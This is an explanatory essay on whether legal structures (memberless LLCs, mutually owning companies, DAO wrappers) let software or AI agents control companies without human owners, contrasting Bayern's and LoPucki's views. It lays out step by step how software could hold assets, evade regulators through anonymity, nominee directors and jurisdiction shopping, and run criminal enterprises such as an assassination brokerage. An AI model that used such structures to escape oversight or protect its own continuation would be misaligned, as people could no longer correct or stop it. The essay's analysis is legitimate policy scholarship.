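# Decentralised autonomous organisations, fiduciary duty and companies run by AI: can legal structures make them dangerous?

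## Legal entities, DAOs and fiduciary duty explained

Company law lets an organisation own property, sign contracts and go to court under its own name. People act for it. Shareholders choose directors, directors hire managers, and managers tell everyone else what to do. Since about 2014, several legal scholars have argued that software could take over all of that work, and that a company could continue to exist without a human owner. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) and AI agents make this argument relevant in practice. A DAO is a group that holds assets and makes decisions through programs on a blockchain. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making payments or signing contracts, without step-by-step human direction.

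In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the law professor Shawn Bayern (2014) imagined a program that runs a network of vending machines. Customers pay in bitcoin, a digital currency that people can send one another without a bank. The program uses the takings to hire people to install and restock the machines, checks that they have done the work, and pays them. Suppose the program also controls a company that holds the machines and the money but has no owner. If a batch of sandwiches made forty customers ill, who could tell the program to stop selling them, and who would compensate the customers?

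### What a legal entity can do

A legal entity is anything the law treats as an actor that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans, corporations, trusts and government agencies all qualify. Ships, animals and trademarks do not, as *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) points out, and neither does software. The vending program is property, like the machines, so it cannot own the takings or bind a supplier to a contract.

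The company can do both, which is why it matters who or what controls it. A program that controls a company can use the company's legal powers even though it has none of its own. Through the company, it can rent a warehouse, open a bank account or hire a lawyer to sue a supplier who fails to deliver. If a task requires a person to be physically present, such as a court appearance, the company can pay someone to go.

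The company is also responsible for its own debts. Much of the debate concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a US business entity whose owners (members) set its internal rules largely through a contract called the operating agreement. Limited liability means that members do not owe the company's debts merely because they own it. If the forty customers win $2 million and the company has $50,000, they will ordinarily collect $50,000, and the members will lose only what they invested. Courts disregard the separation between a company and its owners only in limited circumstances.

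An LLC protects people whose only connection to a harm is that they own the business. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who drafted Delaware's proposed law for AI-run companies, told the local news outlet Spotlight Delaware (2026) that people form LLCs so that owners are not "automatically liable" for the business's obligations. But as Bayern notes, an LLC does not excuse anybody from liability for their own torts, meaning wrongs such as negligence for which a court can award damages. A programmer who carelessly built the vending software to ignore a broken refrigerator could be personally liable whether or not there was a company.

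The forty can therefore sue the company for whatever assets it has, and perhaps a careless designer too, if they can find one. The remaining question is who can stop the program.

### Who controls a company, and whom they must serve

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, shareholders elect a board of directors. The board manages the business or oversees its management, and it hires and fires the executives, who direct the employees. Shareholders vote on some major transactions but do not run the company from day to day. An LLC is more flexible, because its operating agreement can let the members manage it themselves or have them appoint managers.

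In either case, several people could withdraw the sandwiches from sale. An employee might do it unasked, a manager can order it, the board can fire a manager who refuses, and shareholders can vote out a board that does nothing. If a program replaces the managers and there are no shareholders, only outsiders are left to intervene, chiefly courts and regulators.

People who run a company handle other people's money, so the law puts them under a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act loyally and carefully for someone whose affairs you manage. Trustees also owe this duty to their beneficiaries, and business partners owe it to each other. *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024), a study by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes the core of the duty as "single-minded loyalty". Directors of a Delaware corporation owe duties of loyalty and care to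 the corporation and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law.

The duty of loyalty requires a director to act in good faith for the company's benefit, without letting her own interests influence her decisions. A director who has the vending company buy overpriced sandwiches from her own catering firm breaches this duty. If most of the board has a stake in such a deal and someone challenges it, a Delaware court will generally make the directors show that the terms were entirely fair to the company. The duty also covers the company's obedience to the law. A Delaware charter typically permits only lawful business, so a director cannot have the company break the law to make a profit. She must also make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for complying with the law.

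The duty of care requires directors to make informed decisions, which means obtaining the material facts and reading management's reports critically. Courts usually intervene only for gross negligence. Under the business judgment rule, they will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made in good faith and with due care, even if it turned out to be foolish. A corporation's charter may also free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones.

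Neither duty is owed to the people who ate the sandwiches. They can sue the company as any injured customer could. Fiduciary duty helps them only indirectly, to the extent that it keeps directors from breaking food-safety law.

These duties are hard to enforce because the claim against a disloyal director belongs to the company, and the directors, who decide whether the company sues, seldom choose to sue themselves. A shareholder can instead bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. In Delaware the shareholder must normally ask the board to bring the case first, or show that asking would be futile, for instance because most of the directors would be defendants. Members of an LLC can usually bring similar suits. Derivative suits depend on an owner with a reason to go to court, which the ownerless vending company lacks.

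### DAOs and their legal wrappers

DAOs came out of an effort to do without boards and executives altogether. They rest on smart contracts. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out transactions automatically when its conditions are met, and a blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain together, with no central administrator and no practical way to alter old entries. (The name misleads: a smart contract need not be a contract in the legal sense, though it can form part of one.)

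Suppose three hundred cyclists want to put repair stands around their city. Each sends digital currency to a smart contract and gets one token for every $10, until the fund holds $60,000. One of them proposes paying a welder $4,000 for the first two stands. The token holders vote for a week, with one vote per token. The yes votes pass the threshold set in the code, and the smart contract sends the welder $4,000. No treasurer signs anything, and nobody who lost the vote can hold up the payment. If the cyclists later decide that the threshold is too low, they vote on a change to the code.

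DAOs range from a small group of artists to a lending platform with more than 100,000 token holders. The Law Commission found that most are not fully autonomous or decentralised in practice. The original developers often keep a large share of the tokens, and many other holders never vote. In some DAOs, a vote has no effect until a developer updates the code to match it. Moving money from the common fund often requires several people's digital signatures. This mostly helps in holding someone responsible for harm, because there are usually people in the structure who could have stopped it, although they may be anonymous.

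The cyclists have not registered their group. If a stand collapses on somebody, a court will have to decide what the group was in law. The US law firm Frost Brown Todd warns that an unregistered DAO could count as a general partnership, which would make its members personally liable for all its obligations. The Law Commission thinks this is possible in England but often unlikely, because a shifting crowd of pseudonymous token holders may never have agreed to carry on a business together for profit. An English court might instead find that the group was an unincorporated association, whose members are generally liable only for what they or their agents did. An unregistered DAO also has trouble with everyday matters such as leases and bank accounts.

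A legal wrapper is a legal entity set up so that a DAO or an AI agent can act through it in the ordinary legal world. It may cover the whole organisation or do one job for it, such as employing the developers. Wyoming lets a DAO register as an LLC that is either "member managed" or "algorithmically managed", a phrase the statute doesn't define, and lets the DAO's founders reduce or eliminate fiduciary duties. Other DAOs use foundations and trusts in places such as the Cayman Islands and Guernsey, partly for the anonymity. A wrapper can bring back directors, reporting requirements and named participants, which is a drawback for people who took up DAOs to get away from company law. The Law Commission's impression is that more DAOs, perhaps most, now use wrappers despite this.

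### How an AI agent differs from a smart contract

All the cyclists' smart contract does is pay if the vote passes. Somebody set the condition and the consequence in advance, and anyone who can read the code can see what will happen. An AI agent, by contrast, starts from a goal and works out the steps. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, described the agent to Spotlight Delaware as the "doer", whereas a chatbot answers questions. An agent told to keep the vending machines profitable might switch suppliers, raise prices near a stadium on match days, or contest a bill, even if nobody had thought of these moves beforehand.

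Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the purpose of delegating to an agent is to have it make "innumerable decisions that no human conceives of, reviews, or ratifies". They add that an agent's goals can differ from those of its developer and its user, because the goals emerge from training, instructions and accumulated memories that no one fully controls. That makes it harder to assign blame. An investigator can often trace the harm done by a fixed program to a particular rule and the person who wrote it, but there may be no such rule when an agent switches to a cheaper supplier whose sandwiches turn out to be bad.

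The difference also affects how long a company could run unattended. LoPucki thought a simple program on a computer costing a few hundred dollars might run a vending business for years, until circumstances changed in a way it could not handle. An agent that can adapt has little or none of that limitation. The two technologies can also be combined, since a DAO's token holders could vote to put an AI agent in charge of the common fund.

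### Ownerless companies and companies run by software

LoPucki distinguishes two properties that people in this field tend to confuse when they use the word "autonomous". An entity is autonomous if it controls itself, with no owners or members in control. It is algorithmic if software makes its decisions without human participation and the software's creator can no longer modify it. Organisations that nobody owns are old and fairly ordinary. One example is the nonprofit corporation without members, which California law allows. It is autonomous but not algorithmic, because its human directors make all the decisions, including who sits on the board.

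Under LoPucki's definitions, every algorithmic entity is autonomous, so a company whose human owner can replace the software is not an algorithmic entity, however little the owner does in practice. A DAO whose token holders still vote on its decisions is not one either.

The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company with both properties in 1986. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells the story. Rupert Personless, an entrepreneur, founds a corporation with several partners to make widgets. It grows, sells shares to the public and comes to be run by professional managers. Eventually it buys back all of its shares, which leaves it without an owner. It also dismisses its employees and transfers all management powers to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that very little changes in law. Personless Corporation can still enforce its contracts and must still perform them, and it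 still gives to local charities and supports friendly political candidates, as it did when people ran it.

Dan-Cohen used the story to show how little a corporation resembles a person, and he thought "intelligent machine" was a better metaphor. Other scholars have set the story aside as implausible. Reyes replies that blockchains and machine learning now allow something close to it.

Scholars and lawmakers disagree about what the law should do about such a company. Bayern argues that US law already allows an LLC to continue to exist with no members, and that this could be useful, for example because a vending business with no owner to enrich might charge less. LoPucki argues that companies controlled solely by software are dangerous because they could act more ruthlessly than any human controller, would leave the state with no one to imprison, and could copy themselves cheaply. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez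 (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, propose a supervised type of company for AI agents, with a single owner who must keep it adequately funded and officials who can suspend it. Lawmakers in several US states want a human to remain answerable whatever the machine did. Representative Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, wants courts to declare that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind" (Route Fifty, *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025).

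## The view that companies without human members are already lawful

One of Bayern's two reasons for wanting the law to allow ownerless companies is that a business with no owner to enrich could provide cheap service. Many organisations already work roughly like this, including cooperative grocery stores, nonprofit hospitals and mutually owned financial institutions. He thinks some programmers would build such a business for the technical challenge, and that future customers might contribute money to start one. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, added further examples. A program could rent storage space from companies such as Amazon and resell it to the public. Or a wealthy founder could endow a digital library and leave software in charge, because she doesn't trust future managers to keep to its mission.

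His other reason is that an injured person needs somebody to sue. Software that takes payment in bitcoin can do business whether or not the law recognises it. If such a program breaks a supply contract or sends a delivery drone into somebody's car, the victim may be unable to find an owner or an address. A company at least has a name and an address for legal papers, and a court can seize its assets. Bayern imagines a bargain between states and designers in which states allow ownerless companies, and each company must pay a yearly fee, keep a digital address where courts can reach it, and either pay any judgment against it or stop operating. States already impose similar conditions on ordinary LLCs.

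Bayern acknowledges a weakness in this argument. An LLC wouldn't protect a careless designer from liability, so a self-interested designer has little reason to form one. He suggests that future statutes might encourage designers to form LLCs by holding only the company liable for what the software does. The forty sick customers would then have a company with a registered address to sue, but they couldn't sue the designer, who may well have more money.

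### How an operating agreement puts software in charge

Bayern relies on the operating agreement, because LLC statutes let founders write almost any rule about how the company decides. The agreement can provide that the company orders whatever stock the vending program selects and pays whatever invoices the program approves. More generally, an agreement can adopt the output of any system as the act of the company, which Bayern and colleagues call the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle. Bayern (2021) concludes that a contract, or something very like one, can act as a legal entity.

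Bayern (2019) argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that the program can be simple, as long as a court could verify its output. It does need some way to respond to a lawsuit, since a company that ignores one can lose by default, but the founder can put a lawyer on retainer before she leaves. The work of the legal scholar Lauren Scholz suggests the objection that an agreement that defers to software may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a drafter can make this one as definite as necessary.

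Little of this matters while the company has a human member, because she can ordinarily rewrite the agreement at any time. The dispute is about what happens after she leaves.

### A company whose only member leaves

Bayern's main technique has four steps:

1. A founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does what the vending program decides.
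3. She transfers the machines, the computer and any rights in the software to the company.
4. She withdraws.

The first three steps are fairly ordinary, but the fourth is complicated by the rules on companies that have lost their last member. Bayern relies mainly on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006, a model statute that several states have adopted. Under section 701(a)(3), a company dissolves after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". This period is useful in ordinary situations, such as when a family keeps its assets in an LLC and both parents die. The operating agreement might give the children thirty days to decide whether to become members, and the company has no members until one of them does.

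A company statute contains default rules, which the parties can change by agreement, and mandatory rules, which they can't. Section 110(c) of the uniform act lists the mandatory rules, including a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud or oppression. The list doesn't include the rule that a company dissolves after 90 days without members, so the founder can apparently write into the operating agreement that the company will continue without members indefinitely.

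Bayern conceded in 2014 that the omission might be an oversight. The act's amended 2013 version, drafted by the Uniform Law Commission, makes that harder to believe. Bayern quotes its official comment to section 701, which describes the whole section as default rules except for the provisions on dissolution by a court or the state. A comment isn't enacted law, but courts often consult one when they interpret a uniform act.

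State LLC laws also vary. Bayern pointed out on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that a New York LLC can exist without members for 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia lets a founder create an LLC with no members, and sets no default deadline for appointing a new member after the last one leaves. North Carolina no longer requires an LLC to have an initial member. In Minnesota, the 90-day limit on having no members applies only after the first member has joined.

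So an LLC can lack members for a while, but Bayern's argument needs it to be able to lack them indefinitely. Several of these provisions serve "shelf" companies, which a lawyer forms in advance and keeps until a client wants one. Others cover gaps like the family's. In each case, a member is expected to join. Bayern himself describes even New York's adjustable period as a time limit for appointing a new member, and a judge might not accept an agreement that set it at a thousand years.

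### Scherer's objections and Bayern's reply

The lawyer Matthew Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argued that courts would not let the company survive the fourth step. His first argument was that New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute clearly allows for an LLC with no members. If the definition leaves room for 180 days without a member, it can hardly settle how long an LLC may go without one. The Uniform Law Commission also tells its drafters to keep substantive rules out of definitions.

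Scherer argued that the uniform act requires an LLC to be either member-managed or manager-managed, which seems to rule out a company with neither members nor managers. But the act defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so a company with nobody in it counts as member-managed. That result is odd, but it is enough for Bayern's argument. New York's statute also refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer took as a strong sign that the legislature wanted humans in ultimate control. Bayern answers that companies have managed other companies for decades, in New York and elsewhere, and that statutes often use such pronouns for corporations too.

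Scherer also argued that an operating agreement can't govern when a company must dissolve, because the uniform act doesn't expressly give it that power. Bayern thinks this gets the structure of the act backwards, because the act lets an agreement govern the company's activities in general and lists the exceptions.

Bayern has the better of these exchanges, but they are not where the real disagreement lies.

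Scherer also argues more broadly that a court would refuse to read the statute as allowing a permanently ownerless company run by software, whatever its wording, because such a company is so far from anything legislators had in mind. Courts sometimes depart from a statute's wording to avoid an absurd result.

Bayern answers partly by pointing out that companies with a single owner once looked like a loophole too, and nobody now thinks them strange. He also asks how the question would reach a judge. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that the company has no human members, and they sue. It isn't clear what legal wrong they have suffered or what dissolving the company would achieve. For example, it isn't clear whether the seller would get the house back and keep the money.

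If the forty sick customers sue the vending company, dissolution has an obvious use, because a dissolved company must settle its debts before it ceases to exist. Bayern accepts that the state could seek to dissolve an ownerless company, as it could any other LLC. He also writes that he would give up a literal reading of the statutes if it led to bad results. A judge's decision may therefore depend a good deal on what the company has done by then. Bayern's reply cites no judgment on a company set up in this way, so he and Scherer were both predicting what courts would do.

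Bayern also argues that even if the company must dissolve, software could run it during winding up. This period can last years, and during it the company can still sue, defend itself and sell its assets. But this fallback would achieve much less, since a company in winding up is supposed to be closing its business. Bayern and colleagues themselves ask how far such a company could make new contracts, and how long anyone could prolong a phase that is meant to be temporary.

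### Two companies that own each other

Another technique avoids the argument about memberless companies. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, with herself as the only member of each. She gives both an operating agreement that leaves decisions to the vending program. Then she has each LLC admit the other as a member, and she withdraws from both. Each LLC is now the other's only member.

Each company always has a member, so the 90-day period never starts. Each also meets New York's definition, because LLC statutes generally count a company as a "person" and each LLC therefore consists of one person. LoPucki, who thinks such companies are dangerous, calls Bayern's claim that LLCs can exist without members "questionable" under both the New York and uniform acts, and cites Scherer for the view that they can do so only briefly. But he concludes that founders can probably create the A and B pair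 under the LLC statutes of all, or nearly all, US jurisdictions.

Ordinary corporations face an obstacle here. In Delaware, a subsidiary can't vote the shares it holds in its parent corporation, because directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. Bayern notes that LLC statutes typically have no such rule. A and B also don't need to vote on anything as long as the operating agreements leave every decision to the program.

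By default, the sole member of an LLC can rewrite its operating agreement. A is B's sole member and the program decides for A, so the program could apparently rewrite B's agreement, and then A's in the same way. A founder who wants lasting limits on the program has to protect them in the agreements, for instance by requiring an outsider's approval for any amendment, which the uniform act permits.

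A court that found a memberless company absurd might also find it absurd for two companies to have only each other as members. Using two companies deals with Scherer's points about wording, but not with this objection. Bayern's response is mostly practical. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would first have to discover the arrangement, and the two companies could be in different states.

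He also describes a fallback in which the company has human members but they have no power. The founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, and the agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision. To be safe, she pays twenty of them a little more to always vote no. Alternatively, the members could be four friends of the project, with a rule that all four must agree before anyone interferes with the software. A court can dissolve a deadlocked company if a member asks, but rarely does, and the friends could promise one another not to ask.

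LoPucki extended the argument to corporations, which Bayern had ruled out because he understood the law to require a board of human directors. Delaware's statute requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's charter. LoPucki tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose charter provides for management by a company called BA 230 LLC instead of a board. The Delaware Secretary of State granted the charter, which is some evidence that the arrangement is lawful, though not the same as a court upholding it after a challenge. LoPucki argues that two Delaware corporations could manage each other, with one owning all the shares of the other and issuing none of its own. He finds similar openings in the Model Business Corporation Act, on which many states base their corporate law, and in the uniform partnership acts.

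### Why one permissive state is enough

Bayern's argument needs to succeed in only one state, because under the internal affairs doctrine the law of the place where a company was formed governs its internal organisation, wherever it does business. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the rule to corporations in a 2005 case, *VantagePoint v. Examen*, and the uniform LLC act contains a version for LLCs. If Virginia's courts accepted a memberless vending company, the founder could form it in Virginia and put the machines in Ohio. An Ohio court would ordinarily apply Virginia law to decide who runs the company and whether it needs a member.

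Ohio's food-safety rules would still apply to the sandwiches, as would its negligence law, because the doctrine covers only internal matters such as membership, voting and management. But whether a company must include a human looks like an internal matter, so a state can't easily impose that requirement by changing only its own LLC statute, because founders would register elsewhere. LoPucki observes that a company can usually qualify to do business in another state by filing a form and paying a fee.

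### English, German and Swiss law

Other countries' laws are less accommodating. Bayern and colleagues rule out the ordinary UK company because at least one of its directors must be human. They see more promise in the UK's limited liability partnership (LLP), which needs no board and whose two or more members can be companies. Two corporate members could agree that the LLP will act as the software decides, though they would still have a few duties, such as approving the accounts. If the members were UK companies, each would need a human director, so a founder who wanted no humans involved would have to use foreign companies as members.

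In a bolder version, both members leave the LLP at the same moment. Under UK law, a member who lets an LLP carry on for more than six months with fewer than two members becomes personally liable, but here no member would remain, and no explicit rule makes the LLP stop. The LLP probably wouldn't last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and with no members to approve its accounts it would fall behind on its filings until the registrar struck it off. The six authors knew of no litigation on either version in 2017. They take some encouragement from *Salomon v. Salomon*, the 1897 case in which the English courts recognised what was in effect a one-person company, although many had thought the statute did not allow it.

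German lawyers have argued about memberless companies since 1915, when Max Hachenburg published an article on the subject. The usual German private company, the GmbH, needs a member when it is formed, but it can lose its last one, for example by inheriting its own shares. Hachenburg thought it could then continue indefinitely. Others consider any act that would produce such a company void. The prevailing opinion is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main objections is that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could now make them. The software would still have to work through a human, because German law allows only natural persons to be directors of a GmbH.

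They write that under German law a GmbH's single member must be a natural person, but LoPucki reports that it can be another company. LoPucki is right, since German corporations routinely own GmbH subsidiaries. LoPucki also found no German ban on circular ownership, so the A and B technique might work in Germany if each company had a human director.

Swiss law rules out both techniques for ordinary companies. A Swiss stock corporation or LLC must have at least one shareholder or member, can't own all of itself even through a subsidiary, and needs a human director or managing officer. A director could let software run the business, but a court might then hold him liable for its decisions as if they were his own. A Swiss foundation, however, never has members. Its founder dedicates property to a purpose, and the foundation may run a business to pursue it. It needs a board of human trustees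 (at least three, in the government's practice), a purpose that benefits somebody, and permanent supervision by a public authority. Daniel Häusermann developed this analysis in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a response to Bayern. He expected more demand for software-run entities that make profits or do charitable work for people than for entities with no human beneficiaries.

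LoPucki surveyed these three countries and five other jurisdictions: China, India, Japan, the Cayman Islands and the Ras Al Khaimah free trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. All eight required a member or shareholder from the start and none permitted memberless entities, but all allowed another company to be that member. Most still required a human to hold some post, except for the Cayman LLC and the Ras Al Khaimah offshore company. A Cayman LLC must have at least one member "at all times", which rules out Bayern's memberless company. However, LoPucki found no Cayman rule that forbids circular ownership or requires a human manager, so a founder there could apparently set up A and B and leave.

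### Statutes written for DAOs

Bayern and LoPucki worked with statutes drafted with human businesses in mind. By 2021, as Reyes noted, several US states had changed their law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through code. Vermont's statute, which Bayern cites as a sign that lawmakers welcome such structures, lets a special type of LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". That wording covers how the company may take decisions but not whether it can have no members, so the older arguments about membership would come up again.

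Unlike Bayern's techniques, Wyoming's DAO statute requires that a DAO's smart contracts can be updated (section 17-31-109). This rules out the simplest kind of ownerless business, in which a founder puts unchangeable code on a blockchain and leaves it to run. If the vending program ran on such code and kept reordering from the supplier of the bad sandwiches, nobody could correct it.

How useful a power to update code is depends on who holds it. In a typical DAO, the token holders or a few developers hold it, so somebody harmed by the code at least has people to complain to. But section 17-31-109 only requires the code to be changeable and doesn't require that a human be able to change it. If company A held the power to update and an AI agent made A's decisions, the code would be as easy to update as before, but the agent would decide whether to do it.

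## The view that software-controlled companies endanger people

LoPucki agrees with Bayern about most of the law but is alarmed by it. He argues that founders can already hand companies over to software in most of the world, that governments could do little to stop them, and that this makes artificial intelligence much more dangerous. He noted in 2018 that novels and films were full of AI takeovers but almost nobody had explained how software would gain control of anything, and he thought companies could provide the means.

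### What a company gives to software

LoPucki accepts that software without a company could do enormous harm, such as shutting down computer networks, publishing stolen secrets or taking over internet-connected devices. His example is ransomware, which encrypts people's files and demands payment to unlock them. It may be able to commit the crime and collect the bitcoin by itself, but it can do little with the money in the legitimate economy. It can't lease a building, open a bank account, sue anybody or have goods delivered from Amazon, because these all require an identity.

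The program could pretend to be a human, but this would involve fraud, and the pretence could collapse at any time, especially since business partners eventually expect to meet the person. A company avoids these problems because software that controls one company can lawfully form others, and people in business are used to dealing with companies that send a different employee each time. The software can therefore trade openly while hiding that no human is in charge. A company would also help a criminal program launder its takings, since launderers commonly pass money through a series of companies.

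### What changes when no human is in control

Bayern had argued in 2015 that giving software its own company adds little to what it can already do "with a single willing collaborator" who is a legal person. Most AI programs belong to companies, whose managers can give the software as much control as they like. If they give it complete control, the result looks just like an algorithmic entity. Bayern therefore saw few drawbacks in letting people experiment.

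LoPucki replies that even a bad collaborator offers some protection. Software may detect that its actions are harming people and still continue, unless someone has programmed it to avoid harming them. Almost any human controller, however unscrupulous, would refuse to do some things, so an algorithmic entity has more options than a human would.

A human controller can also be threatened. The state can imprison her, and her friends and relatives can shame her. If she plans a bombing, she risks her own life, whereas an algorithmic entity risks only the money it spends. The entity might protect itself as a means to its goal, so outsiders could steer it away from a particular method, but LoPucki thinks they could never deter it from the goal.

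His third reason is that software is easy to copy. He put the price of a new company at as little as $70 and the time needed at as little as an hour. A crime boss who wants ten companies has to recruit ten people he can trust or run all ten himself, and in the second case a court has grounds to treat them as one. Software can simply run ten copies of itself. If a court shuts one down, the others carry on. (It isn't obvious why a court that would merge ten companies run by one man would not do the same to ten run by one program.)

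LoPucki also imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90 percent likely to ban algorithmic entities. If an entity has a copy in each, an average of one copy will survive. The chance that at least one survives is about 65 percent if the ten decisions are independent, but only 10 percent if the governments all decide together, for instance through a treaty. The value of copying therefore depends a good deal on whether governments cooperate.

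### Why he expects crime first

Having nobody to imprison gives a criminal business a large advantage that human rivals can't match, though it does little for an honest vending business. LoPucki therefore expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime and terrorism, at least at first. One commentator had suggested an automated assassination brokerage, and LoPucki describes how it might work. The software matches killers with customers, an anonymous LLC hides where the software is, and the fees pass through layers of other companies.

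Somebody still has to launch such an entity and then give up control of it. LoPucki lists five motives:

- Terrorism: the founder wants the software to raise money for attacks or carry them out.
- Benefits: the software pays its surplus to the founder or her friends, harasses her opponents, or manipulates share prices.
- Impact: she wants to change the world in some way, perhaps after her death. This could mean a charity that can't stray from her instructions, or money spent on promoting her racial prejudices.
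- Curiosity: people have written computer viruses for no profit at all.
- Avoiding liability: she gives the software a general goal, such as maximising returns, and lets it choose the method. If it chooses a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that she intended one.

LoPucki concludes that these motives "assure" that people will launch algorithmic entities once the technology is available. That seems likely enough in the case of curiosity, since one curious person would be sufficient. But not all the motives fit his criminal scenario, because an entity that sends money to its founder leaves a trail to her. The last motive also has limits, as he partly acknowledges, because prosecutors might still convict the founder of recklessness.

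### Dispersion, mobility and detection

LoPucki describes three obstacles that regulators would face. He calls the first dispersion, meaning that software can control so many types of entity that if one were banned, founders would just use another. His evidence includes his two-company loop and his survey of eight foreign jurisdictions. Many of those jurisdictions require a human director or representative, but he doubts that this achieves much, because there is a large trade in nominee directors, whose contracts typically commit them to follow instructions and to resign on request. Guardian reporters found two people each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. The law requires directors to act in the company's interest, but someone on 4,000 boards can't be exercising much judgment on any of them.

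LoPucki finds stronger protection in companies that sell shares to the public. US securities law requires anyone who controls more than 5 percent of the shares to disclose the stake, and a controlling shareholder with no humans behind it would attract investigators. He thinks software could hide its control of such a company only by committing securities fraud.

Mobility is the ease with which a company can change the law that governs it. The simplest way to do this is to form a second company elsewhere, transfer the assets to it on paper and dissolve the first. Companies can often also merge or convert across borders. Six of the eight jurisdictions LoPucki surveyed let companies both enter and leave by at least one of these methods, while China and Japan allowed neither. Host countries may also have to accept a company they would not have created. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European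 Court of Justice held that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company that did no business in Britain, even though its owners had chosen Britain to avoid Danish minimum capital rules.

But changing a company's registration doesn't move its physical property. If the vending company moved its registration from Virginia to Nevada, its machines would still be in Ohio, and an Ohio court could seize them to compensate the forty sick customers. LoPucki accepts that governments have this power over local assets and can set conditions for foreign companies that want to do business, but he says they seldom use these powers to regulate how those companies are run. Changing registration protects a company much better if it owns only digital currency and rents its server.

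Detection is the most basic of the three problems, because officials can't enforce a ban on software-controlled companies unless they know which companies those are. They would need to know each company's beneficial owner, meaning the human who ultimately owns or controls it. When LoPucki wrote, probably no US state asked for this information. Delaware required the names of the person who filed the papers, an agent to receive legal documents and a contact person, none of whom had to know who was in charge. LoPucki filed an annual report for his own test company, BA 230 Corporation, without naming a director. Delaware accepted it and listed the company as in good standing.

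He also relies on an experiment by the political scientist J.C. Sharman and colleagues, who emailed 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that form companies for clients, in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents. The experiment tested whether humans could get anonymous companies, but software sending the same emails would presumably have received similar answers.

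### How charter competition connects the obstacles

Governments earn fees by registering companies and compete for the business, a practice called charter competition. According to LoPucki, company fees and taxes supplied 27 percent of Delaware's budget in 2004. A company keeps the law of its place of registration wherever it operates, so a state that banned software control or demanded owners' names would lose registrations to its neighbours, and the companies it turned away could still trade there. LoPucki concludes that this competition tends towards no meaningful regulation. In his view, it explains why there are so many permissive types of company, why companies can move so easily and why officials ask so few questions.

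The Yale law professor Roberta Romano defended the competition in 1993 as the "genius of American corporate law", because states that want the fees must offer rules that investors like. Supporters also commonly argue that these rules affect only shareholders, directors and officers, all of whom chose to take part. LoPucki's best reply is that company law also settles who or what may control a company, and how much the police can find out about it. Those rules affect people who never agreed to them, including anyone the company injures.

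### His remedy and his doubts about it

LoPucki thinks four changes would be necessary. Governments would have to regulate artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) directly, by requiring certain features in its programming and checking that developers had installed them. They would have to prohibit software from controlling companies and make every company reveal its beneficial owners. They would also need automated international cooperation that could trace money across borders as it moved. More fundamentally, he wants governments to stop competing to sell company charters.

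Bayern wrote that legislatures could "easily amend the LLC acts" if they disliked ownerless companies. LoPucki objects that Bayern never explained what the amendment would say, and that charter competition would defeat it. He expects opposition from states that depend on charter fees, from privacy advocates, and from criminals who already use anonymous companies. The US Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that corporations may spend money to influence elections, so a wealthy company run by software could also help pay for the campaign against regulating it.

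His main example of political failure was a bill to make US companies report their beneficial owners. Versions of it had been before Congress for nearly a decade, and he thought it was unlikely to pass. Congress passed a version in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting.

Some of LoPucki's pessimism comes from assuming that governments will fail to regulate software directly, by finding and destroying programs that break the rules. He acknowledges that they might succeed, but makes this assumption for the purposes of his article because the question is a technical one that he doesn't try to answer. If the assumption is wrong, gaps in company law matter much less.

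### How much of the argument needs very capable AI

LoPucki's examples range from a vending program on a cheap computer to AI more intelligent than any human, and his argument works better for some of them than for others. A simple program can control a company and hold its money for years, and no threat of prison will affect it. But it can't respond to a proposed ban by moving to another state, or think of a cruel method that its author left out. It is ruthless only in the sense that it follows its instructions mechanically, without regard for harm. Police who found it could switch it off without resistance.

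Evading regulators requires software that can plan, compare legal systems and give instructions to nominees. In 2018 such software was mostly a forecast. LoPucki cited IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and a survey in which the median expert expected human-level AI by 2040. AI agents have since made this part of his argument much less speculative.

The company seems less important for an extremely capable AI. Software that could outwit the world's governments could probably also bribe or deceive a few people into holding property for it, so Bayern's point about the single collaborator is strongest here. LoPucki's argument is most convincing for agents of intermediate ability, which can run a business and file the paperwork but can't count on finding a human accomplice who will stay loyal. That is a narrower claim than his warning that human survival may be at stake.

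### Whether the danger comes from the missing owner, the missing manager or anonymity

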